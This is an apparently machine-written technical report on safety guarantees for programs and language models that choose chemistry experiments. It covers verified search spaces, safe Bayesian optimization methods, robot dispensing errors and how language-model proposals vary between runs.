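# Safety guarantees for language models that choose chemistry experiments: verified search spaces, per-proposal checks and statistical bounds

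## What does it mean to make an experiment-choosing program safe by checking its whole search space?

Reaction optimization is the search for the conditions under which a chemical reaction gives the most, the purest or the cheapest product. The conditions are whatever a chemist can change without changing the reaction itself, such as the solvent that dissolves the ingredients, the base or catalyst that helps them react, the concentration and the temperature. Chemists have long done this search by hand, often varying one condition at a time. In closed-loop optimization, a program picks a set of conditions, a robot runs the reaction, an instrument measures how much product came out, and the program uses that measurement to pick the next set. The review *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* traces the first use of this method on chemical reactions to 2007, when DeMello and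 co-workers applied it to making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. Laboratories that run the whole cycle with little human help are now called self-driving laboratories.

In this report, the proposer is the program that chooses the next experiment, and a proposal is an experiment it suggests, including the reagents, amounts and conditions. Some mixtures of ordinary chemicals explode, and a proposer that works only from measured yields will not avoid them on its own. People can check each proposal as it comes, or they can check every experiment the proposer could ever pick before running the first one. Checking everything in advance gives a much stronger assurance where it is possible, and it often is for the optimizers that chemists have mostly used. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have recently begun to choose experiments too, but the way they work makes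 it much harder to determine everything they could pick.

### How an optimizer picks and how a language model picks

The usual proposer is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next point in a fixed search space. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes this as a loop that starts from some initial results. Each round fits the model, scores the candidate conditions, runs the one with the highest score, and adds the result to the data. The model is typically a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted yield and a standard deviation for every untested condition. The standard deviation is small close to conditions the robot has already run and large far from them. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its standard deviation into one score. A common choice is expected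 improvement, the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

Suppose the best yield so far is 72%. Condition A has a predicted yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and condition B has a predicted yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 20. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.2 percentage points for A and 3.4 for B, so the optimizer runs B. B scores higher because its yield is much more uncertain. Favoring uncertain conditions makes the method efficient, and it is also why nobody should count on an optimizer to stay near familiar chemistry. But the optimizer always picks the highest-scoring condition in the search space, and it never scores conditions outside that space.

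A language model arrives at a proposal by another route. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe a large language model as a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word (in practice, for each possible fragment of a word). To generate text, a program draws one of these pieces at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back in. This is sampling. The probability of a whole proposal made of pieces w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on is a product:

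p(proposal | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × p(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

A prompt in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) casts the model as an expert chemist, describes a palladium-catalysed reaction that forms a carbon–nitrogen bond, sets a budget of 50 experiments in ten rounds of five, and requests combinations of four ingredients. The model continues the text, and the continuation is the proposal. If a simpler prompt requested only a base and a solvent, the model might give probability 0.10 to "sodium hydride" as the base and, after that choice, 0.05 to "DMSO" as the solvent. It would then propose the two together once in every 200 proposals on average. These numbers are invented, but the pair is a real explosion hazard. No step in this procedure checks the proposal against a list of permitted experiments. The 2026 paper's prompt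 does contain such a list and an instruction to use only names from it, but the instruction is more text for the model to condition on. It shifts the probabilities but does not by itself set any of them to zero.

Chemists still have a good reason to want language models to choose experiments. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared them with Bayesian optimization on six datasets of 768 to 5,684 experiments, each covering every combination of its options. On the five datasets with a single objective, the best language models consistently matched or beat Bayesian optimization, and their lead grew as good conditions became rarer. But the benchmark can only score proposals that match a row of a finished table, so it can't test the difference that matters most for safety, which is that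 a language model can propose experiments outside the table.

### The two premises

Let S be the search space, the set of all experiments the proposer is allowed to choose.

- **Containment:** every proposal lies in S.
- **Safety:** every member of S is acceptably safe to run.
- **Conclusion:** every proposal is acceptably safe to run.

A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal. If people have judged every experiment in the search space S acceptably safe before the campaign starts, S is called a verified set, and a safety argument that relies on this check is called a set-based guarantee.

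The argument is useful mainly because neither premise depends on how the proposer chooses experiments. Any proposer can be described as a probability distribution π(x | h), the chance that it proposes experiment x after past results h. The chance of a dangerous proposal is the sum of π(x | h) over all dangerous experiments x. By the safety premise, every dangerous experiment is outside S, and by containment, every experiment outside S has probability zero. The sum is therefore zero for any π and any past results. It stays zero over any number of experiments because there is no small risk per experiment to add up.

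The conclusion therefore holds however the program chooses experiments from S. An optimizer with a coding error that ranks conditions backwards would waste months of robot time, but it wouldn't hurt anyone. The same is true of a rule that picks at random, or one written by somebody hostile, as long as that person can only pick from S. However, the safety judgement has to apply to each experiment as the laboratory will actually run it, which may mean alongside 95 others on the same plate, several of them identical.

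A language model's proposals can vary from run to run without being unsafe, as long as they all stay inside the verified set S. Removing the randomness would not make the model safe by itself, since it could still return the same dangerous mixture every time. Safety depends on the proposer's support, the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Containment is the claim that this support lies inside S. It holds by construction for a Bayesian optimizer that picks the highest-scoring option from a fixed list, but developers have to ensure it for a language model that produces free text.

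### A toy example with 120 conditions

A reaction with four possible bases (sodium hydride, potassium carbonate, caesium carbonate and potassium phosphate), five solvents (dimethyl sulfoxide [DMSO], tetrahydrofuran [THF], toluene, dioxane and anisole) and six temperatures (25, 40, 55, 60, 80 and 100 °C) has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible conditions. Suppose one rule forbids combining sodium hydride with DMSO, and another forbids heating a solvent above its boiling point.

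| Solvent | Boiling point (°C) | Conditions at first | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMSO | 189 | 24 | 6 (sodium hydride, all temperatures) | 18 |
| THF | 66 | 24 | 8 (all bases, at 80 and 100 °C) | 16 |
| Toluene | 111 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Dioxane | 101 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Anisole | 154 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | | 120 | 14 | 106 |

The worst sensible proposer picks uniformly at random and learns nothing. Over 50 picks from the original 120 conditions, its chance of choosing at least one of the 14 forbidden ones is 1 − (106/120)⁵⁰, or about 99.8%. If it can pick only from the remaining 106, that chance is zero for any number of picks, even though the proposer is no better than before.

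The safety premise depends on knowing about hazards like the one behind the sodium hydride rule. Sodium hydride is a strong base and DMSO a very common solvent, and chemists have mixed them for decades. Sheng and Yang, in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents*, report that 4.5 grams of such a mixture detonated at around 90 °C in a calorimeter, an instrument that heats a small sample and tracks the heat it gives off. They also say that four major organic chemistry journals publish more than 120 papers a year using sodium hydride with DMSO or one of two similar solvents, although reports of severe explosions go back over fifty years. A pair of reagents can therefore be routine in the literature and still explosive, and a proposer that learned its chemistry from the literature would presumably pick up the routine use more easily than the hazard.

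Dropping all six conditions removes 5% of the search space and avoids having to decide which of the cooler ones are safe. University of Iowa's *Safety Minute* (2023), summarizing a 2019 study by Yang and co-workers, says a mixture with 9.7% sodium hydride begins to decompose at 56.8 °C, which would put 25, 40 and 55 °C below the onset. But DowDuPont's slides on the same study, *Potential explosion hazards with using DMSO and DMF in chemical reactions*, show a first, minor release of heat from 39 to 120 °C, with enough gas to raise the pressure tenfold. By that figure, only 25 °C is below the onset. Onset temperatures depend on the sample and on the instrument's sensitivity, so a cut-off a degree or two below a published value leaves too little margin for a robot.

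These two rules illustrate the method and are far from a full hazard review. They allow dioxane at 100 °C, one degree below its boiling point. They don't cover the explosive peroxides that THF and dioxane can form in storage, or the hydrogen gas that sodium hydride gives off when it reacts with anything acidic. They also don't consider which molecules are reacting or in what quantities. A reviewer would have to resolve all of these issues before calling the 106 conditions a verified set.

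### Real search spaces

Real search spaces are far larger. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, optimized a Mitsunobu reaction, a common way of joining an alcohol to another molecule. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future*, list the options: 6 azadicarboxylates and 12 phosphines (the two reagents that drive the reaction), 5 possible amounts of each, 5 solvents, 4 concentrations and 5 temperatures, which make 180,000 combinations. The standard conditions at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb gave a 60% yield. The optimizer started from a random batch and found three sets of conditions with 99% yield in four rounds of ten experiments.

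The optimizer will choose only 40 of the 180,000 possible experiments, but nobody can tell in advance which 40, so a set-based guarantee has to cover all 180,000. This is often feasible because the total comes from multiplying a few sets of options. There are only 6 × 12 × 5 = 360 combinations of chemicals, and each appears in 500 versions that differ in amount, concentration and temperature. A chemist could review each combination at its most hazardous setting and apply the verdict to the other 499 versions. That works if the chemist knows which setting is the most hazardous. It is usually the hottest and most concentrated one, but a reaction that runs too cold can build up unreacted material and then release its heat all at once.

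A search space can be fixed without being verified. Shields and colleagues chose the components of their space from experience at Bristol Myers Squibb. Choosing this way surely excludes some bad ideas, but it is mainly a judgement about which conditions might work. Fixing the space satisfies the containment premise, but the safety premise still has to be established.

How well the program chooses is a separate question from whether its choices are safe. Shields and colleagues built a game in which fifty chemists and engineers from industry and academia looked for the best conditions for a different reaction, picking from 1,728 combinations whose yields the team had already measured. Of the fifty, 28 came within 1% of the best yield, while the optimizer did so in every run. The players and the optimizer were equally safe, since neither could choose anything outside the 1,728 combinations.

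### Building the rules into the optimizer

Deleting rows works when S is a list, but many conditions, such as temperatures and flow rates, vary continuously, and then S is a region described by a rule. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) extends an existing optimizer, Gryffin, to respect such rules. It addresses a common problem: given a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C and a set of solvents, most optimizers treat every pairing as available, so the range that suits water also applies to THF, which should stop at 66 °C. Before the campaign, the user supplies a constraint function c(x) that labels any condition x feasible or infeasible. The optimizer may search only the feasible conditions, which form a subset C of the full space.

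The optimizer starts its search for the highest-priority experiment from random points, discarding any that c(x) marks infeasible and drawing again until it has enough. It then improves the remaining points by small moves. For numerical variables, it stops as soon as a move would leave the feasible region C. For choices such as solvent, it accepts only moves that stay within C. An alternative version generates new candidates from old ones, as a genetic algorithm does, and moves any that land outside C back to its boundary. Both versions produce only feasible experiments. The method slows down when C is a tiny part of the whole search space, and Hickman and colleagues advise against letting C fall below about 1% of it.

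They tested five strategies, including plain random search, on mathematical test problems, repeating each run 100 times. All five obeyed the constraints throughout. On the problems with a finite number of options, random search had to try about half the feasible space before it found the best point, much worse than the Bayesian methods. Since compliance is built in, the result is mainly a check that the code does what its designers intended. It also illustrates the two-premise argument, because the choice rule affected performance but not compliance.

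These are hard constraints, which permit no experiment outside C. Hickman and colleagues distinguish them from soft constraints, which push the optimizer away from unpromising regions but leave the whole space open. A soft constraint can make dangerous proposals rare, but that does not provide a set-based guarantee. An instruction in a language model's prompt works much more like a soft constraint than a hard one.

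Industrial software divides the work in the same way. In *BoFire* (Dürholt, Asche and colleagues, 2024), a package that BASF, Evonik and Boehringer Ingelheim helped to write, the user declares a "domain" of inputs and constraints before selecting a strategy for generating proposals. The paper's running example is a paint made from 20 possible compounds, with no more than five in any test mixture. The user can change the strategy without changing the domain. Whoever has reviewed the domain does not need to review the strategy, at least where the constraints are known in advance. Regions that the software has to learn from results offer a weaker guarantee.

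### What one published filter removes

In *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), working mainly at the drug company Roche, include an explicit safety rule in a large optimisation campaign. They treat the search space as a finite set of combinations that a chemist considers plausible, which allows automatic filtering. The filter can remove reaction temperatures above the solvent's boiling point and "unsafe combinations like NaH and DMSO" (NaH is sodium hydride). The toy example uses the same two rules.

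Their main test was a nickel-catalysed Suzuki reaction, which joins two carbon atoms. They began with 120,000 combinations of 50 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 4 nickel catalysts, 4 bases, 10 solvents, 3 co-solvents and 5 temperatures. The boiling-point rule alone removed 32,000 of these, more than a quarter, leaving 88,000. If ligand, catalyst and base play no part in that rule, it excluded only 40 of the 150 possible combinations of solvent, co-solvent and temperature. For a second reaction, catalysed by palladium, they report 39,600 combinations from 80 ligands, 3 catalysts, 11 base systems and 15 solvents. That equals 80 × 3 × 11 × 15, so no combination seems to have been removed, perhaps because none needed to be. But Sin and colleagues present the filter as a way to remove "impractical" conditions and do not describe a hazard review of what remained, so it would be a stretch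 to call either space a verified set in the full sense.

The containment half of the argument, however, still applied after several changes to the rule for choosing experiments. The first plate of 96 reactions came from Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly over a space without using any knowledge of the chemistry. Bayesian optimization chose the next plates. When the fourth plate brought no improvement, the team judged the optimizer's suggestions for the fifth too exploratory and switched to a rule that ranks conditions by predicted result alone. They also ran the plate suggested by the original rule for comparison. The new rule found yields of up to 76%, compared with about 5% on two plates designed by chemists. Switching rules raised no new safety question because all the optimizer's plates drew on the same 88,000 conditions.

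A check of the whole search space does not cover combinations added later. Sin and colleagues kept their space fixed throughout, but they suggest that future campaigns could let chemists modify it along the way. Adding an eleventh solvent would introduce 50 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 12,000 unchecked combinations before filtering. The optimizer would start scoring them in the next round, somewhat favoring those with the least data.

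## How strong is that guarantee for an ordinary optimizer?

The set-based argument is valid, so it can fail only if one of its premises is false. The safety premise is false if a reviewer approves something dangerous. Containment fails, in effect, if the robot runs something other than what the optimizer chose. Both can happen with an ordinary optimizer. Some optimizers also start without a full verified set and learn which conditions are safe during the campaign, which usually makes the guarantee probabilistic.

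### What a hazard review can miss

Software can enforce a list of rules perfectly and still let a dangerous experiment through, because the people who wrote the rules may have missed a hazard. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, put safety limits in the first step, when scientists frame the problem and no model exists yet. The optimizer will treat anything the scientists overlook at that step as allowed. If one of the toy example's 106 remaining conditions were dangerous, 50 random picks, with repeats allowed, would include it about 38% of the time. A good optimizer could be more likely to pick it, since a hot, concentrated mixture may be both the most hazardous option and the most productive.

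Heat is easy to misjudge because its effect depends on the size of the vessel, so a safety verdict for one vessel does not cover a larger one. A reaction releases heat throughout its volume but loses it through the walls. A vessel ten times larger in every direction has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the wall area, so each square centimetre of wall has to carry away ten times as much heat. A mixture that stays cool in a 0.1 mL well may therefore run away in a 100 mL flask, as rising temperature speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases heat more quickly.

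A reviewer who compares the ingredients with a list of known explosives can also miss an explosive that forms when the ingredients react. Sodium azide, a common reagent, can react with the common solvent dichloromethane to form diazidomethane, which is explosive.

Checking every pair of ingredients would catch that case but could still miss interactions among three. Hydrogen and oxygen can be mixed at room temperature without reacting, but adding finely divided platinum can ignite them. A check that covers only reactions between pairs at room temperature would pass all three pairs. Any chemist knows this example, but a reviewer might not recognize the danger in a less famous combination.

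The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of ingredients. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues) describes a University of Liverpool campaign in which a mobile robot tested catalysts that use light to make hydrogen. Each recipe could contain up to ten ingredients from a menu of 25, which gives 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and about 7.1 million possible sets of ingredients, ignoring amounts. The only compatibility rule forbids one of the 300 pairs, sodium hydroxide with hydrochloric acid. Both solutions are so dilute that the rule was presumably meant to prevent pointless recipes rather than dangerous ones. A single rule was reasonable for milligrams of powder in 5 mL of liquid, but a laboratory with harsher reagents would need many more.

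### What the robot actually runs

Containment applies to proposed experiments, but only the experiment the robot runs can hurt anyone. The Liverpool team compared the amounts requested with the amounts dispensed in all 912 experiments, most of them chosen by a language model and the rest by chemists. Recipes specified liquids in steps of 0.25 mL and powders in steps of 0.2 mg, so a dispensing error of one full step would produce a neighbouring recipe.

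| | Dispenses | Off by less than half a step | Off by half to a full step | Off by a full step or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids | 4,526 | 4,510 (99.6%) | 3 (0.1%) | 13 (0.3%) |
| Powders | 143 | 77 (54%) | 26 (18%) | 40 (28%) |

The liquid station weighs what it pumps and corrects itself as it goes. Powders were much less reliable. One sample of titanium dioxide was off by a full step in 7 of 10 dispenses, compared with 3 of 39 for a sample of tungsten oxide. Overall there were 53 full-step errors, about one for every 17 experiments. The robot would presumably make the same errors for a Bayesian optimizer.

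Many such errors only turn one permitted recipe into another, which is harmless if reviewers have verified the whole search space. But an error at the edge of the space can produce a recipe outside it. For example, the Liverpool rules cap the total powder at 10 mg, so a recipe that calls for exactly 10 mg falls outside the search space if it receives 10.2 mg.

Verifying a margin around each point solves this problem. If execution errors never exceed ε, the proposer may choose a condition x only when every condition within ε of x is also safe. This shrinks the permitted region by ε on all sides. With a heater accurate to within 5 °C, the highest permitted setting for dioxane falls from 101 to 96 °C, which rules out the 100 °C setting in the toy example.

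Margins require many more reviews when several amounts can be wrong at once. If each of ten ingredients can come out one step low, correct or one step high, a single recipe has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. Reviewing only the version with the most of every ingredient is enough if that version is always the most hazardous, but not when one ingredient dilutes or cools the others.

The reviewer also needs to know the largest possible error. The Liverpool summary groups together all errors of a full step or more, so it doesn't give a maximum, although the team's logs of dispensed amounts could supply the largest error seen so far. No margin covers a wrong bottle or a stuck valve. The laboratory can only estimate how often such faults happen, so the safety of the experiment as run is already partly statistical.

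### A verified region in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have an official version of the verified region. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) calls it a design space, meaning a set of combinations of materials and process settings that a company has shown to give a product of assured quality. (ICH is an international body that harmonizes the rules for medicines.) The company proposes the region, and the regulator assesses and approves it. After that, only moving outside the region counts as a change, which would normally start a regulatory approval process. Yu and colleagues use "design space" for whatever an experimenter can adjust, whether or not anyone has checked it.

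The guideline covers product quality, so a process could stay inside its design space and still endanger the people running it. But its requirements deal with some of the same problems as a hazard review. A company that develops a design space at small scale has to justify using it for full production and discuss the risks of scaling up. The company also can't build a design space by testing each variable separately, because such tests may miss interactions, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025). Suppose a process works from 20 to 80 °C at low concentration, and from low to high concentration at 20 °C. High concentration at 80 °C is still untested and could be the worst case.

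The agency lets companies choose which interactions to study, provided they justify the selection with a risk assessment. It treats staying inside the region as a separate task for a "control strategy" of measurements and limits on the running process. This matches the division between the safety premise and containment. However, companies don't have to find where the process fails, so the margin around an approved region may be unknown.

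### Learning the safe region during the campaign

All of this assumes that people can label conditions as safe or unsafe before the campaign. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls safety straightforward in that case, since a program can check each choice before the experiment runs. Safety is harder to guarantee when a limit depends on something only experiments can reveal, such as how hot a new mixture will get.

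The best-known method for this case is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs a measurable safety score f(x) and a threshold h, and counts a condition x as safe if f(x) ≥ h. For a chemical reaction, f could be the headroom, meaning the number of degrees between the mixture's peak temperature and the vessel's limit, with h = 0. SafeOpt then works as follows:

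1. People supply a starting set of conditions that they already know to be safe, and a number L, the fastest that f can change between nearby conditions.
2. From the results so far, a Gaussian process gives each condition confidence bounds μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how cautious the bounds are.
3. The algorithm adds a new condition x′ to the safe set only if some condition x already in the set has a lower bound ℓ(x) high enough that ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
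4. Within the safe set, it considers conditions that might be the best and conditions that might help the set grow. It runs the one with the widest bounds, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

Suppose a reaction at 40 °C has a lower bound of 30 degrees of headroom, and each extra degree of heating uses up at most 2 degrees of headroom. SafeOpt can then certify settings up to 55 °C. If it runs 55 °C and finds a lower bound of 12 degrees there, it can go on to 61 °C. (The original version maximizes the same score that it has to keep above the threshold. Later versions let the user track yield and safety separately, as a chemist would need to.)

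Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment in a campaign is safe. The user chooses δ. With δ = 0.01, at most about one campaign in 100 would include an unsafe experiment. But the proof assumes that f changes no faster than L and that its RKHS norm, a measure of its overall complexity, stays below a known bound B. It also assumes that measurement errors are limited in size and average out to zero.

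Chemistry can break these assumptions. Wakabayashi and Otsuka consider it often reasonable to expect similar results from nearby temperatures or pressures, but what counts as "nearby" depends on how the user represents and scales the variables. There is no obvious distance between two solvents. A mixture may also start to decompose abruptly, so f may be steepest where the danger begins. Measurement errors can be lopsided too. The Liverpool gas detector saturated at high hydrogen levels and probably read too low. The same error in measuring a hazard such as pressure would make dangerous conditions look safe.

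### The gap between the proof and the software

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found a more basic problem. The theoretical formula for β often produces bounds so wide that the algorithm can't explore. As far as they could tell, every existing implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, such as always setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. The final column shows how far the best condition found had risen from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

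| Version | Never got started | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
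| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With β fixed at 2, safety violations seem tolerable on average, but more than a quarter of the runs on the worst function broke the safety limit. Fiedler and colleagues' Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes β properly, removed the violations. However, it requires the norm bound B, and they know of no way to derive B from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. Guessing B too low is unsafe, and guessing too high often stops the campaign before it starts. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most algorithms of this kind still use a fixed β.

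Their other remedy, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), decides which conditions are safe without the statistical model. It uses only the latest measurement y at condition x, the limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. A new condition x′ joins the safe set if y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L × distance(x, x′) between x and x′, so the true score at x′ is at least h. If L and E are correct, no run can have a true score below h. A bad statistical model can then waste experiments but can't make them unsafe, as with a fixed verified set.

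LoSBO's results in the table benefit from information that no laboratory would have about an unknown reaction. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%. Estimating L from experiments doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments would have to be safe before L was known. Still, a chemist can reason about how fast a temperature could rise much more easily than about an RKHS norm.

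*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), by contrast, presents a method that needs no assumptions about the safety score but allows some unsafe experiments, at a rate the user chooses. That may suit a campaign in which a violation ruins a sample, but not one in which it causes an explosion.

### Which guarantees are already statistical

| Arrangement | Kind of guarantee | What it depends on |
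|---|---|---|
| Fixed verified set with a margin | Set-based | A correct hazard review, and no execution error larger than the margin |
| Fixed verified set without a margin | Set-based for the proposal, statistical for the experiment as run | A correct hazard review, and a known rate of execution errors |
| LoSBO | Set-based, with a set that grows during the campaign | Correct limits on slope and measurement error |
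| SafeOpt with a computed β | Statistical: probability 1 − δ for the whole campaign | The smoothness and noise assumptions |
| SafeOpt with a fixed β | None | |
| Online conformal prediction | Statistical: a chosen rate of violations | Willingness to accept some unsafe experiments |

It would therefore be unfair to hold a language model to a standard of certainty that ordinary optimizers don't always meet. Mistakes in hazard review and dispensing can make an experiment unsafe whether a language model or an ordinary optimizer proposed it. But when an ordinary optimizer chooses from a fixed verified set, its choices add no further risk.

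## What makes a language model propose different experiments from one run to the next?

A language model that writes free text is not restricted to a verified set of experiments, so the risk depends on what it proposes. A laboratory might test the model on a hundred prompts, find nothing dangerous, start the campaign, and then get different behaviour a week later for any of several unrelated reasons. The text-generation software draws words at random. The model reads different documents and results as the campaign goes on. Computers round the same sum differently depending on what else they are calculating. People reword prompts, and providers change the software they run under the same model name.

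### Temperature

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how software turns these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives the other tokens more of a chance.

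Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with four options that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these are a model's scores for the four bases in the earlier toy example, treating each name as a single token:

| Temperature | Potassium carbonate (2.5) | Potassium phosphate (1.35) | Caesium carbonate (1.0) | Sodium hydride (−1.0) | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.0000025% | 99% |
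| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.08% | 76% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the model propose sodium hydride about 24 times less often, but no temperature above zero rules it out. If the dangerous option has the top score, lowering the temperature makes the model propose it more often.

Some software drops unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 would keep the first three bases, which total 98.1%, and give sodium hydride a probability of exactly zero. However, the software recalculates which tokens to keep at every step, so unlike a fixed list of banned reagents, this method would allow sodium hydride again if a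 prompt raised its score enough.

One randomly drawn token can change everything after it, because the model conditions each token on the ones before it. If it draws "DMSO" as the solvent, it will likely assign different probabilities to the possible temperatures than if it had drawn "toluene". The effect is larger when the model works as an agent, which means it can call tools such as a web search and continue from the results. A different token can then lead to a different search, which changes the text the model reads next.

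The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Fixing the seed therefore reproduces a run if nothing else has changed. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, even with a fixed seed, a web page can change and a provider can process two requests under different conditions.

### Sixty restarts of the Liverpool campaign

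Yeow and colleagues measured how much a model's proposals vary in a working laboratory. They restarted GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model that had chosen experiments for their Liverpool campaign, 20 times in each of three conditions. Each restart produced one batch of 16 recipes, for a total of 320 per condition. The model received only a description of the experiment in the first condition, the description and ten reference files in the second, and all of these plus the record of 23 earlier batches and a new instruction for the next phase in the third. Every restart within a condition began with the same inputs.

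To compare restarts, the team treated each recipe as a point with 25 coordinates, one for each possible ingredient. They averaged the 16 recipes in each batch to find its centre, then measured the distances between centres.

| | No files, no history | Files, no history | Files and 23 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between restarts | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Recipes in the later best family | 1 of 320 | 2 of 320 | 194 of 320 |
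| Restarts that proposed this family | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

On a scale where each ingredient's full range counts as 1, a distance of 0.28 corresponds to a difference of 1.4 mL in one liquid with a range of 0 to 5 mL. A distance of 0.07 corresponds to 0.35 mL, not much more than the smallest step of 0.25 mL. The restarts also overlapped heavily, with two recipes from different restarts on average only 6% to 15% farther apart than two from the same batch. The batches that the robot ran in the campaign were also typical of the restarts.

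Although the model looks fairly repeatable by these averages, especially late in the campaign, they are a poor guide to the rare proposals that matter to a laboratory worried about explosions. The recipe family (a set of ingredients in any amounts) that did best in the first 20 batches combined an organic light absorber called nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and the detergent SDS. With files but no history, the model proposed this family only twice in 320 recipes, both times in the same restart. After 23 batches, the family made up 61% of the recipes.

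If that mixture had been hazardous, a reviewer who examined five of the 20 early restarts would have had a 75% chance of never seeing it. This is the kind of recipe that early tests are most likely to miss. A campaign is meant to move the proposals towards productive recipes that nobody knew about at the start, and some of these may be hazardous. The family of recipes that gave the model its best result of the campaign, which added a second light absorber, was even rarer, appearing in none of the 640 early recipes and in 3 of the 320 later ones.

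These figures probably understate how much a model's proposals would vary between runs if it could name any reagent, because GPT-5.1 had to choose from the Liverpool menu.

### Errors that recur

A laboratory could run the model several times and distrust any proposal that the other runs don't support, but this catches mistakes only if the runs make different ones. The Liverpool robot added platinum as chloroplatinic acid, which is only about 40% platinum by mass. In the real campaign, the model treated the whole mass as platinum, so its recipes contained well under half the intended amount. Of the 20 restarts with files, seven attempted the same calculation, and most of those made the same error.

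In Liverpool this only weakened the catalyst, but the same kind of error could make a recipe with a hazardous reagent several times stronger than the model intended. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 20% of runs and a laboratory compares three runs. If the mistakes are independent, all three runs will make it 0.8% of the time. If the mistakes come from one misunderstanding, the figure could be as high as 20%.

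Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* that models differ greatly in this respect. They wrote 285 prompts in which a person or animal at little risk and a more vulnerable object both need attention, such as a dog standing in shallow water and an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Neither choice is dangerous. Each model answered every prompt four times, to show whether its less expected choices are scattered or concentrated.

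GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31% of its answers. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of doing so, about 77% of the prompts would have produced at least one such choice in four tries. Only 35% did, because the model made the same choice every time on 92% of prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the low-risk person or animal first in only 14% of its answers, but these were spread over 36% of the prompts, not far from the 46% expected if its answers were independent. It made the same choice every time on 65% of prompts.

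So rerunning a prompt would expose many of DeepSeek V4 Pro's unusual choices but few of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A laboratory needs to try many different prompts to learn about a model as consistent as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Documents, past results and failed tools

In the Liverpool restarts, the text given to the model affected its proposals more than the random draws did. Attaching the ten files reduced the effective number of distinct kinds of recipe from 9.3 to 5.8. SDS was proposed at least once in 14 of 20 restarts, up from 4, while hydrochloric acid nearly disappeared from the proposals.

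Yeow and colleagues traced much of this to a single paper about the light absorbers. Every restart with the files used it. Without the files, the model had to search for literature itself. It found the paper in only 25% of those restarts, and in half of them it found a different paper, which warned that SDS harms hydrogen production in a similar system. Two restarts with identical prompts could therefore get opposite advice about SDS, depending on what the search returned.

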